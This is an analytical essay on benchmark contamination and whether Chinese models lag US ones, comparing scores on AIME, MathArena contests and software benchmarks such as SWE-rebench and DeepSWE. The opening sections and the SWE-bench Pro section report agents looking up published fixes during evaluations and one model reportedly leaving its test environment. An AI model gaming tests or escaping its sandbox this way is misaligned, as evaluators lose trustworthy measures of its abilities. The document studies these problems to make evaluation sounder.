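An agent with internet access can also find an answer during the test. CAISI distinguishes this from contamination of the training data because it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. CAISI reviewed its past evaluations in a report published in late 2025 and found a few cases in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had looked up solutions. It found none for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked, though it warns that its search may have missed some. The Chinese models were less capable as agents, which may fully explain the difference.

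The practice has since become more common. The coding-tool company Cursor had an AI auditor examine runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of real software problems. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked the main sources of leaked fixes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by about as much on the altered *MaxxBench* tasks. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost even more than Opus 4.8, while the GPT models generally lost less. The published comparison includes no models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

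Chinese models may well do the same when they can. Chivers reports in Semafor that Kimi K3 left its test environment during a cybersecurity test whose answers were available online. In response to similar problems, Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* sets out rules for everyone that deny credit for solutions found on the internet and require a full record of every successful run.

China's published lag compares a new Chinese model with an older US one, and Cursor found that older US models gained much less from looking up answers. Claude Opus 4.6 lost under one point in the stricter test. Looked-up answers in US scores therefore probably don't make the lag seem much longer than it is. If new Chinese agents look up answers as often as Opus 4.8 does, their scores would be more inflated than the older US model's, and the published lag would be too short. No one appears to have measured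 how often they do this.

### Closed models and reasoning training

The evidence on memorisation covers Chinese models far better than US ones, largely because the Chinese companies publish more. Baidu, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Tencent released base models that anyone can run without the usual stopping signals. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their frontier models. Outsiders can still ask a finished closed model to reproduce a fix, but they can't run its base model or, in most cases, read its full reasoning.

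Researchers don't always need open weights to look for signs of memorised tests. ITHome reports that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, two days after Schaeffer and Räuker published their study. They presumably used the version on Moonshot's servers, so they needed to see the model's reasoning but not its weights. Researchers could study a US company's models in the same way if it showed their full reasoning.

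Running the test by Qin and colleagues on the Llama base models, which Meta has released, would make the comparison of base models fairer and should require little change to the test. If a Llama model reproduced as much of HumanEval as ERNIE did, the ERNIE result would look like a general problem with training on web text. Until someone tries this, counts of contaminated models by country mostly reflect which developers have let outsiders examine their models.

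Even full access to a finished model may not be enough to show that it was trained on test questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated small models and then tested whether they could detect the contamination. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, along with worked answers from a stronger model. This version averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a version given the same kind of training without the test questions, so the contamination added 8.8 points. It added 7.4 points for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

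The researchers then tried ten detection methods. They scored each by the probability that it would rank a question the model had trained on above one it hadn't, so 50% is no better than guessing. Methods based on loss reached about 73%. The best method averaged 89%, but it requires knowing what the training data looked like, which outsiders seldom do.

Contamination became harder to detect after a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions, and harder still as training continued. The training made the model more confident in its answers generally, so the probabilities it gave to answers on familiar and unfamiliar questions became more alike. Most of the extra points from contamination remained. After the same training, the contaminated Qwen model was still 5.0 points ahead of its clean counterpart, and the contaminated Llama model was 6.3 points ahead.

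Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to a step in the training algorithm that reweights each update and limits its size. The traces stayed visible under a simpler algorithm without this step, and became harder to find when the step was added. Many reinforcement learning methods include a similar step, so the problem probably affects most current reasoning models.

Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to detect. When the researchers took models that could already reason well and trained them on test questions with worked answers, nearly all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident both on the questions they were trained on and on similar ones they had never seen. This makes contamination harder to distinguish from benchmark-targeted training, because training on some of a test's questions has also prepared the model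 for the rest.

These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the 8.8-point figure may not apply to frontier models. The difficulty of detecting memorisation is more likely to apply, because frontier models go through much more reinforcement learning. The finished Chinese and American models used to measure the published lag could therefore pass a test for memorisation and still have inflated scores.

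## Recent contest problems in mathematics and programming

A model can't have trained on problems from a contest held after its release, so testers don't need to check whether it memorised the answers. Because contests recur, testers can also compare a model's scores on an older public edition with its scores on a new one.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built the *MathArena* benchmark around this idea. They run models on a new contest within hours or days of its end, four times per problem, and average the results. Their leaderboard marks every model released after the contest.

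Two contests matter most here. The AIME, an American high-school exam, has two papers every February with 15 questions apiece, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder and less well known.

### What can still leak

A contest is certain to be absent from a model's training data only if it took place after the model's release. The developer's stated training cutoff is a poor substitute for the release date, because developers often add newer material in later training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. Its training data could therefore include the physics olympiad of July 2025.

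For a closed model, even the release date can mislead, because the company may update the version on its servers. *ScienceArena* (2026), which covers science olympiads, warns that release timing alone doesn't prove a model never saw the problems. Solutions often appear online soon after a contest. Balunovic and colleagues think this hardly affects their results, since retraining a model takes longer than the few days they wait. It is a bigger worry for scores collected months later.

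Some new contest problems resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 AIME problems of 2025 and found 8 in similar form. For HMMT, they found 1 out of 30. Most of these were easy problems that strong models would probably have solved anyway.

Practice on the same style of problem is the hardest leak to rule out. Past contest problems are standard training material. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compares 135 AIME problems from 2022–2026 with DAPO, a training set of contest problems, and finds that 53 overlap. Removing these and two others left only 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023.

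This practice carries over to new exams. *Seirênes* (2026) further trained a small Alibaba model from September 2024 on a pool of public mathematics problems, and its score on AIME 2026 rose from 5.3% to 17.8%. The original model can't have seen that exam, so the gain is unlikely to come from memorised answers. A fresh contest can't detect this kind of training, because the training gives the model real, if narrow, skill at contest problems.

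### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Two editions of an exam may differ in difficulty, so Balunovic and colleagues use human results to account for this. If the top 1% of contestants score 5 points lower in one year than in the other, a model's score should also drop by about 5 points.

By this measure, many models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024 compared with AIME 2025. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had the largest gap, about 40 points. But the researchers conclude that most leading models had been contaminated with AIME 2024, so the problem wasn't confined to Chinese developers. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include it.

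*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a different method to check whether AIME 2025 became contaminated in its turn. It predicts each model's AIME 2025 score from its score on MATH-500, the older set of competition problems:

log-odds on AIME 2025 = α + β × (log-odds on MATH-500) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the exam, otherwise 0)

If developers had trained on AIME 2025, later models should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive. For 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This test could easily miss modest contamination, and it doesn't separate Chinese models from US ones.

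Calculating an extra drop requires scores for the same models on both editions. The table uses Artificial Analysis's scores and pairs each Chinese model with a US model with a fairly similar score on AIME 2024.

| Chinese model | AIME 2024 → 2025 | US model | AIME 2024 → 2025 | Extra drop | Standard error (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.3% → 76.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% → 87.7% | 12.3 points | 13 points |
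| MiniMax-M1 | 84.7% → 61.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% → 73.3% | 14.7 points | 15 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 84.0% → 82.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% → 73.3% | −7.0 points | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 52.0% → 41.0% | GPT-4.1 | 43.7% → 34.7% | 2.0 points | 18 points |

The standard errors are large because each exam has only 30 questions. If a model attempts N problems four times each and scores p on average, the standard error of its score lies between

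√(p(1 − p) / 4N) and √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a score of 90%, the standard error is 2.7 to 5.5 points on a 30-question exam and 3.9 to 7.7 points on a 15-question exam. MathArena uses the lower figure, which treats all attempts as independent. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues for counting problems instead, which gives the higher figure, because running a model again on the same problem doesn't add a new problem. The higher figure is safer for predicting how a model would do on next year's exam.

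The table's standard errors combine four such upper figures. Since both models in a pair took the same exams, the true errors may be a third smaller. Even if they are, none of the four extra drops is clearly different from zero.

Averaging over more models gives a more suggestive result, with a mean drop of 13.7 points across seven Chinese entries and 4.1 across eleven US models. The difference remains when the drops are measured in odds, which fell by a factor of about 2.0 for the Chinese models and 1.4 for the US ones. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer exam wasn't harder for people.

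This comparison deserves little weight. Most of these models came out after February 2025, when both exams were already public, so the newer exam can't be treated as unseen for them. Kimi K2 also seems to be counted twice among the seven Chinese entries, with AIME 2025 scores of 57.0% and 49.5%.

The most serious problem is that the result depends on who ran the test. MathArena scored DeepSeek R1-0528 at 89.2% on AIME 2025, 13 points higher than Artificial Analysis did. With that score, the model would have lost almost nothing from one year to the next. Among the 13 models with AIME 2025 scores from both testers, the Chinese models' extra drop is about 6 points with Artificial Analysis's 2025 scores and about 1 point with MathArena's. Mixing two testers' scores isn't a proper way to measure a drop, but the effect shrinks so much that it could be mostly due to the test harness.

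Results from other testers are also weaker. In scores from the research group GAIR, Chinese models lost an average of 19.4% of their AIME 2024 score, and Western models lost 15.6%. In scores from the testing company Vals AI, the losses were 11.2% and 10.8%. The AIME results therefore give some reason to suspect an extra drop for Chinese models from 2025, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

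### A less famous contest

Another approach is to compare a famous exam with an obscure one from the same year, because developers have less reason to train for the obscure one. MathArena includes one such contest, CMIMC, which is held at Carnegie Mellon University and has 40 problems in the 2025 set.

GLM 4.5, from Z.ai, scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 and 71.3% on CMIMC, a loss of 22 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 90.0% to 85.6%, a loss of about 4 points. GLM 4.5 therefore lost nearly 18 points more, and the standard error of that difference is at most 12 points. Both models have open weights, so releasing weights can't explain the difference.

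But the losses vary more between developers than between countries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed US model, fell from 87.5% to 58.1%, a larger drop than that of any Chinese model tested on both contests. The two DeepSeek models from late summer 2025, V3.1 and V3.2-Exp, lost 10 and 16 points.

An even larger drop in the same data probably comes from a technical fault. A later version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 92.5% on AIME but 45.8% on BRUMO, a contest at Brown University. Its predecessor had scored 86.7% on BRUMO. Overfitting to AIME seems unlikely to make a model so much worse than its predecessor at similar problems.

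### The contests of 2026

By 2026, the best models were scoring close to the maximum on AIME and HMMT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena's expansion into harder tasks, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both and that these exams no longer distinguish between frontier models.

The cleanest comparison on AIME 2026 uses models released before the contest. According to Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 92.7% on the first paper, Kimi K2.5 92.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 93.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 90.6%. The site is a weak source, and the scores differ by less than one question, which is worth 6.7 percentage points on a 15-question paper. If these scores are about right, the Chinese models matched two leading US models without having seen the problems.

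LLM Stats' *HMMT Feb 26* (2026) lists scores of 97.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max and 95.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on HMMT 2026. Both companies reported their own scores, and both models came out after the contest, in April and May.

The best models are further from a perfect score on MathArena's newer tests. Apex consists of 12 problems from 2025 contests that four models, three of them American, failed on every attempt. The Apex Shortlist has 48 problems that at least one of the four models solved at least once. USAMO, the US national olympiad, has six problems that require full proofs. Three language models graded the proofs for MathArena, and researchers then reviewed every solution. ArXivMath has 103 questions with definite answers, drawn from research papers that appeared between January and April 2026.

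| Model | Country | Contests with final answers | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 92.3% | 98.2% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | US | 85.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 82.3% | 95.2% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 78.3% | 47.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 76.1% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 72.5% | 51.2% | 56.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | China | 66.1% | 44.6% | 45.0% |

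The first column of scores shows how near-maximum results on an exam can hide a gap between models. It appears to be a simple average of AIME, HMMT, Apex and the Apex Shortlist, since GPT-5.5's scores of 97%, 97%, 80% and 94% average 92%. If V4 Pro scored about 95% on AIME and HMMT, as DeepSeek's own HMMT figure suggests, it must have averaged about 57% on the two Apex sets to reach 76.1% overall, compared with 87% for GPT-5.5. The gap would then be 2 points on the easier exams and 30 on the harder ones. This could happen without overfitting, because strong models already solve nearly every problem on the easier exams, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

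The release dates make it harder to blame contamination for V4 Pro's weaker proofs. The USAMO took place in March and V4 Pro came out on 24 April, so DeepSeek had at least a few weeks in which it could have added the problems to the training data. GPT-5.4 came out in early March, probably before the exam, and scored 34.5 points higher. V4 Pro also beat Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. OpenAI's models are far ahead of everyone else's on proofs, including its US competitors'. However, the exam has only six problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* itself cautions against using such contests to rank models.

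A DeepSeek model has also done well on new problems from the Putnam, a very hard proof contest for North American undergraduates. In December 2025, the organisers graded AI solutions alongside those of the best students. DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale, running inside software that has it check and improve its proofs, scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants.

### Programming contests

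Programming contests allow a similar comparison because every problem has a date. With LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after the model's release. Lower scores on the later problems could mean that those problems are harder, so testers also need a US model released at about the same time for comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro would make a good pair, since Epoch AI dates their releases 50 days apart.

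Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, criticise LiveCodeBench because it lacks the contests' private test cases, so a faulty program may pass. They instead submitted models' programs to the contest site Codeforces, using problems from the previous six months, and gave each model a rating comparable to those of human participants. Of the 33 models, OpenAI's o1-mini came first with 1578 and QwQ-32B-Preview second with 1261. Under the usual Elo formula, o1-mini would be expected to beat QwQ-32B-Preview about 86% of the time. Most of the other models ranked in the bottom quarter of human participants.

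QwQ-32B-Preview has the most inflated AIME 2024 score but ranks second on recent programming problems, which suggests that it was both badly overfitted to that exam and unusually capable for its time. A large drop on one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict how a model will rank on others.

These ratings are too old to show how far Chinese models lag now. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), which has olympiad medallists judge models' programming, is also too old because it predates DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1.

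### Full marks at the 2026 olympiad

In July 2026, two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai. Huawei entered a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, entered dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The year before, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

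The conditions were good for a fresh test because companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu also says that the test ruled out human help. According to Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the company claims to be the first with a perfect score under the IMO's official grading procedure.

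Confirmation from the organisers is harder to find. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP report, quotes Xiaohongshu about submitting its solutions for official grading but quotes nobody from the IMO. The official scoreboard it mentions covers the human contestants. Until the organisers publish the AI results, the perfect scores are best treated as plausible company claims.

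They wouldn't put China ahead even if confirmed. The Standard also reports an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and Moonshot. By his account, all four scored 42, which is full marks. Systems of quite different ability can also get full marks on six problems. A system that fully solves 80% of such problems would get all six right about a quarter of the time, and one that solves 95% would do so about three quarters of the time.

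### Does contest skill carry over?

If Chinese developers trained more narrowly for contests than US developers did, their models should lose more ground on mathematics that doesn't resemble contest problems. ArXivMath is a rough test of this, with questions drawn from recent research. MathArena adds new questions each month, so developers have had little time to train on them.

The three Chinese models in the table show no sign of an extra drop from the contest average to ArXivMath. They lost 17.9 points on average, compared with 18.3 for the four US models. They also lost less in odds, which fell by factors of 2.1 to 2.4 for the Chinese models and 2.3 to 4.2 for the US models.

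The comparison could miss an extra drop of a few points, because each model's loss has a standard error of about 6 points. It is also limited because research questions with a single definite answer still resemble contest problems in format. BrokenArXiv asks models to prove false statements and gives credit for refusing. The large gap there is again between OpenAI's newest model and nearly all the others, with GPT-5.5 scoring 71.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and V4 Pro 14.2%.

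Even if neither Chinese nor US models overfit, the real gap between them would remain. V4 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on ArXivMath but 7 points behind GPT-5.4 and 14 behind GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out 64 days before V4 Pro, is also ahead. V4 Pro therefore lags by at least two months on these questions, and the lag could be longer because the table leaves out older US models that may have reached the same score earlier.

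## New software tasks written or collected after training

Contest problems need only a short program, but the benchmarks that companies quote most for coding agents use whole software projects. Many of these benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that the projects' maintainers have already fixed. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets the original bug report and the code from before the fix, and its changes have to pass a set of tests. The maintainers published their fixes on GitHub, where AI companies collect training data, which probably explains why frontier models could reproduce some of the fixes in OpenAI's audit.

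Testers can avoid this by collecting newer bugs as they appear, or by writing tasks that have no published fix.

### SWE-rebench

SWE-rebench automatically collects recent GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them, and it dates each task. The leaderboard marks a model in red if any task in the chosen period is older than the model. According to *SWE-rebench* (2025), all models run in the same minimal agent, with identical prompts and up to 128,000 tokens of context.

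SWE-rebench (2026) lists 57 tasks from 46 projects for February 2026. The public benchmark scores come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which also uses one simple harness for nearly every model. The table includes each Chinese or US model that scored above 50% on the February tasks and clearly matches an entry on Vals AI's list. The tasks are fully fresh only for models released before February.

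| Model | Country | Released before February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | No | 78.2% | 65.3% | 12.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | US | Yes | 75.8% | 64.4% | 11.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | US | No | 78.2% | 62.8% | 15.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | No | 78.8% | 62.3% | 16.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | No | 77.4% | 60.7% | 16.7 points |
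| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | Yes | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | US | No | 78.0% | 58.2% | 19.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | US | Yes | 72.4% | 56.8% | 15.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | Yes | 75.0% | 52.5% | 22.5 points |
| GLM-5 | China | No | 71.4% | 62.8% | 8.6 points |
| GLM-5.1 | China | No | 76.4% | 62.7% | 13.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Yes | 67.6% | 60.9% | 6.7 points |
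| GLM-4.7 | China | Yes | 69.4% | 58.7% | 10.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Yes | 70.0% | 58.5% | 11.5 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Yes | 60.2% | 57.4% | 2.8 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | No | 74.2% | 54.6% | 19.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | No | 73.8% | 51.9% | 21.9 points |

The Chinese models lost 11.9 points on average and the US models lost 15.6, so the Chinese models' extra drop was −3.7 points. The odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.7 for the Chinese models and about 2.1 for the US models. Among the eight models released before February, the Chinese models lost 7.9 points on average and the US models lost 14.9, an extra drop of −7.0 points.

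This is weak evidence that US models are more overfitted, because strong models score nearly the same on the February tasks. Even with five attempts per task, no model solved more than about 75% of them. In October 2025, all the models together had solved only 72.5% of that month's tasks. If some tasks are close to impossible, perhaps because their tests are faulty, strong models would all get similar scores just below the highest score possible. The models with the highest public scores, which are mostly American, would then show the largest drops whether or not they are overfitted.

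The result also changes from month to month. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) and AI-Radar (2026) give scores on 48 tasks from January. On these tasks, five Chinese models scored 28 points lower than on Verified, and five US models scored 27 points lower. GLM-5 was 10.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in January but 2.5 behind in February.

SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per attempt for the February tasks, which may have contributed. The five Chinese models scored 17.5 points higher in February than in January, while the three US models in both sets gained 12.9. Chinese models tend to use more steps and tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged about 84 turns per problem in February, so the old limit would have cut off many of its attempts. But an earlier experiment that doubled the limit for GPT-5 raised its score by only 2 points, so the different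 tasks probably explain part of the change.

The choice of public score matters about as much. CodeSOTA, a site that collects reported results, lists GLM-5 at 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified and MiniMax M2.5 at 80.2%. Both scores are about 6 points above Vals AI's, while the US scores it lists are 2 to 5 points above. Using the reported scores would therefore make the Chinese drops look about 3 points worse relative to the US ones. Simon Willison published results from a run by SWE-bench's own team, in which GLM-5 tied with GPT-5.2 at 72.8%. That run shares eight models with the table. For the seven other than DeepSeek V3.2, the extra drop is about 1 point using the run's scores and −1 point using Vals AI's. Including DeepSeek V3.2 would lower both figures. SWE-rebench is best read as showing an extra drop near zero, give or take several points.

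### DeepSWE

The company Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for existing open-source projects. Most ask for a new feature rather than a bug fix. The solutions never went into the projects, so a model can't have learned them from the projects' code.

According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the agent gets the project and a written request, and works without internet access. The harness adds the tests only at grading time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* notes that these tests were written by hand instead of taken from an existing fix. The tests check what the finished program does and accept any working design. According to Epoch AI, each model attempts the full set of tasks four times, and running out of time or context counts as failure.

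The table gives Datacurve's scores from late spring 2026, except for MiniMax-M3, which an outside tester ran. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* (2026) reports both Datacurve's scores and the outside tester's. The Verified scores are again from Vals AI, which lists the DeepSeek model only as DeepSeek V4.

| Model | Company | Country | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | US | 82.6% | 70% | 13 points |
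| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | US | 78.2% | 56% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | US | 82.0% | 54% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | US | 77.4% | 32% | 45 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | US | 78.8% | 28% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | US | 73.0% | 24% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | 76.2% | 24% | 52 points |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | China | 74.0% | 19% | 55 points |
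| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | China | 76.4% | 18% | 58 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | China | 75.0% | 13.3% | 62 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | US | 78.8% | 10% | 69 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 77.4% | 8% | 69 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | US | 75.0% | 5% | 70 points |

The Chinese models did much worse on these tasks. They lost 59 points on average, 16 more than the US models' 43. The odds of success fell by an average factor of about 17 for the Chinese models and about 8 for the US models.

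The US average combines very different results, though. The five models from OpenAI and Anthropic lost an average of 31 points, while Google's three lost 63, more than the Chinese average. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro are within 1.4 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but on DeepSWE they scored 56%, 10% and 8%. Treating DeepSeek's score as proof of overfitting would therefore imply that Google's model was overfitted too.

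Long tasks can also produce big drops without any overfitting, because an agent has to get every detail right. Suppose a task has n requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability r. Then

probability of solving the task = rⁿ

A model with an r = 0.98 chance of meeting each requirement would solve 96% of tasks with two requirements and 67% of tasks with twenty. A model with r = 0.90 would solve 81% and 12%. The second model's score falls 40 points more than the first's, and its odds of success also fall by a larger factor, though neither model has memorised anything. Real requirements aren't independent, but MiniMax-M3's failures are broadly consistent with this pattern. Of its 94 attempts that didn't pass every test, 35 passed at least 90% of the tests for the new feature.

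This can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, models with the same r would also score the same on DeepSWE. Models that tie on SWE-bench Verified must differ in some other way, such as how well they keep track of a long task or how much the public test overstates their ability.

The time limit explains little of MiniMax-M3's low score. The tester made one attempt per task, with 90 minutes of working time and no token limit. The model solved 15 tasks in time and four more after running over. Another 12 attempts ran out of time without a solution. Counting all 16 of these overtime attempts as successes would raise the model's score to only 27%, about half of GPT-5.4's. The run isn't an official result, and with only 113 tasks the standard error is about 3 points, but neither could explain such a large difference.

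Reasoning effort might matter more. Datacurve ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort and Opus 4.7 at its maximum, but lists no setting for the Chinese models. The WinCentral, a weak source, reports that moving from medium to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's SWE-rebench score from 58.9% to 62.7%. The effect could be larger on longer tasks, but it would have to be several times larger to fully explain the Chinese models' extra drop.

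DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions can now be downloaded, so the set is no longer fresh for newer models. Datacurve's revised version, described in DeepSWE (2026), keeps the same tasks but grades them more cleanly, with similar results. In the replication by Qin and colleagues that autumn, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the 89 tasks that *MaxxBench* alters, whereas V4 Pro had solved 8% of the full set a few months earlier. Training on the published tasks could explain some of this rise, but V4.1 Flash also solved most of the altered versions, so it is unlikely to have only memorised the solutions.

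### SWE-Bench ProMax

*SWE-Bench ProMax* also uses large tasks, but Chinese models do much better on it. In this paper for the COLM 2026 conference, Shi, Xu and colleagues test refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. From 29,782 candidate code changes, they kept 170 across seven programming languages. The average solution edits 11.5 files. Experts rewrote every task description and removed tests that rejected valid solutions or checked unstated requirements.

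The researchers gave every model up to 300 steps and $10 per task, and ran them all in two harnesses.

| Model | Country | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | US | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 26.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5 | China | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | China | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 26.5% | 32.9% |

In OpenHands, the richer harness, GLM-5 scores 4.7 points below GPT-5.2, but with 170 tasks the standard error of that gap is up to about 5 points. The choice of harness affects scores more. GPT-5.2's score nearly doubles from mini-swe-agent to OpenHands, where it takes 115 steps on average instead of 25, while Gemini 3 Pro's falls by 7 points. The US models average 3 points more than the Chinese models in mini-swe-agent and 2 points less in OpenHands.

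GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 lost 46 points between Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified scores and the ProMax scores in mini-swe-agent, which is the same simple type of harness that Vals AI uses. The three US models lost 50 points. The Chinese models therefore show no sign of an extra drop, whether the change is measured in points or in odds.

Shi and colleagues built the test from code changes made after January 2025, but the models came out between late 2025 and early 2026, so some of the original changes could be in their training data. The benchmark itself didn't exist yet, so no developer could have trained for it. The $10 limit probably lowers US models' scores slightly. Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $4.77 per task, compared with $0.24 for GLM-5, and may sometimes have run out of budget.

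The age of the US models may partly explain why ProMax's results differ from DeepSWE's. GPT-5.2 came out about two months before GLM-5, and ProMax doesn't include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which had the largest leads on DeepSWE. A Chinese model can match a slightly older US model on ProMax and still be well behind the frontier.

### SWE-bench Pro and its private tasks

SWE-bench Pro would allow a more direct test. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes how the tasks are divided into public, held-out and commercial sets. The commercial tasks use companies' private code, so a model is much less likely to have seen them. Running Chinese and US models on the public and commercial sets, which contain the same kind of task, would give the four scores needed to calculate whether the Chinese models' scores drop more.

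The commonly quoted scores don't show whether Chinese models lose more ground on new tasks, because they cover the public tasks or are reported without naming the task set. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. That gap shows how much harder the new tasks were, but the comparison includes no Chinese models.

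Even scores on the public tasks depend on the harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit organisation, ran every model it tested on the 731 public tasks in the same command-line harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in that harness and 54.7% in OpenAI's own, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 mini are 38.3%, 50.7% and 54.4%. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3 points higher in the CAIS harness than Anthropic had reported. The best harness for one company's model can therefore be a poor choice for another's, even among US companies.

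CAIS also found agents looking up the published fix in the project's stored history or on GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub's main addresses. Intern-S2-Preview's developers likewise altered the official test environment to stop agents from reading the fixes in the project's history. A company that uses the unaltered environment may therefore get a higher score.

Harness choice also affects comparisons between Chinese and American models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* (2026) lists two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different harnesses, 50.5% and 43.0%, and two for Kimi K2.5, 47.3% and 42.8%. If each model's scores come from the same pair of harnesses, Kimi trails Claude by 3.2 points with one harness and 0.2 points with the other.

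### Country, model size or laboratory

GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 both appear on three of these tests. They score 76.4% and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 62.7% and 62.8% on SWE-rebench, and 18% and 56% on DeepSWE. GLM-5.1's score fell slightly less than GPT-5.4's between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench, which uses newer bugs of the same kind. It should have fallen further if memorised fixes were inflating its Verified score. GLM-5.1 therefore seems weak at DeepSWE's longer tasks in particular, so SWE-bench Verified would understate its lag even without overfitting.

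This argument is stronger against contamination than against benchmark-targeted training, because a developer that trains heavily on GitHub bug fixes will also do well on SWE-rebench, where the tasks have the same format. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 also came out after the February tasks. GPT-5.4 ran at a lower effort setting on SWE-rebench than on the other two tests.

Model size seems to matter on DeepSWE. GPT-5.4 mini lost 27 points more than the full GPT-5.4, a larger difference than the 16 points between Chinese and US models. Kimi K2.6 has the same DeepSWE score as GPT-5.4 mini and a Verified score only 3 points higher, so it lost only slightly more than a US model of similar ability. Size doesn't explain everything, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which isn't one of Google's small models, did worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

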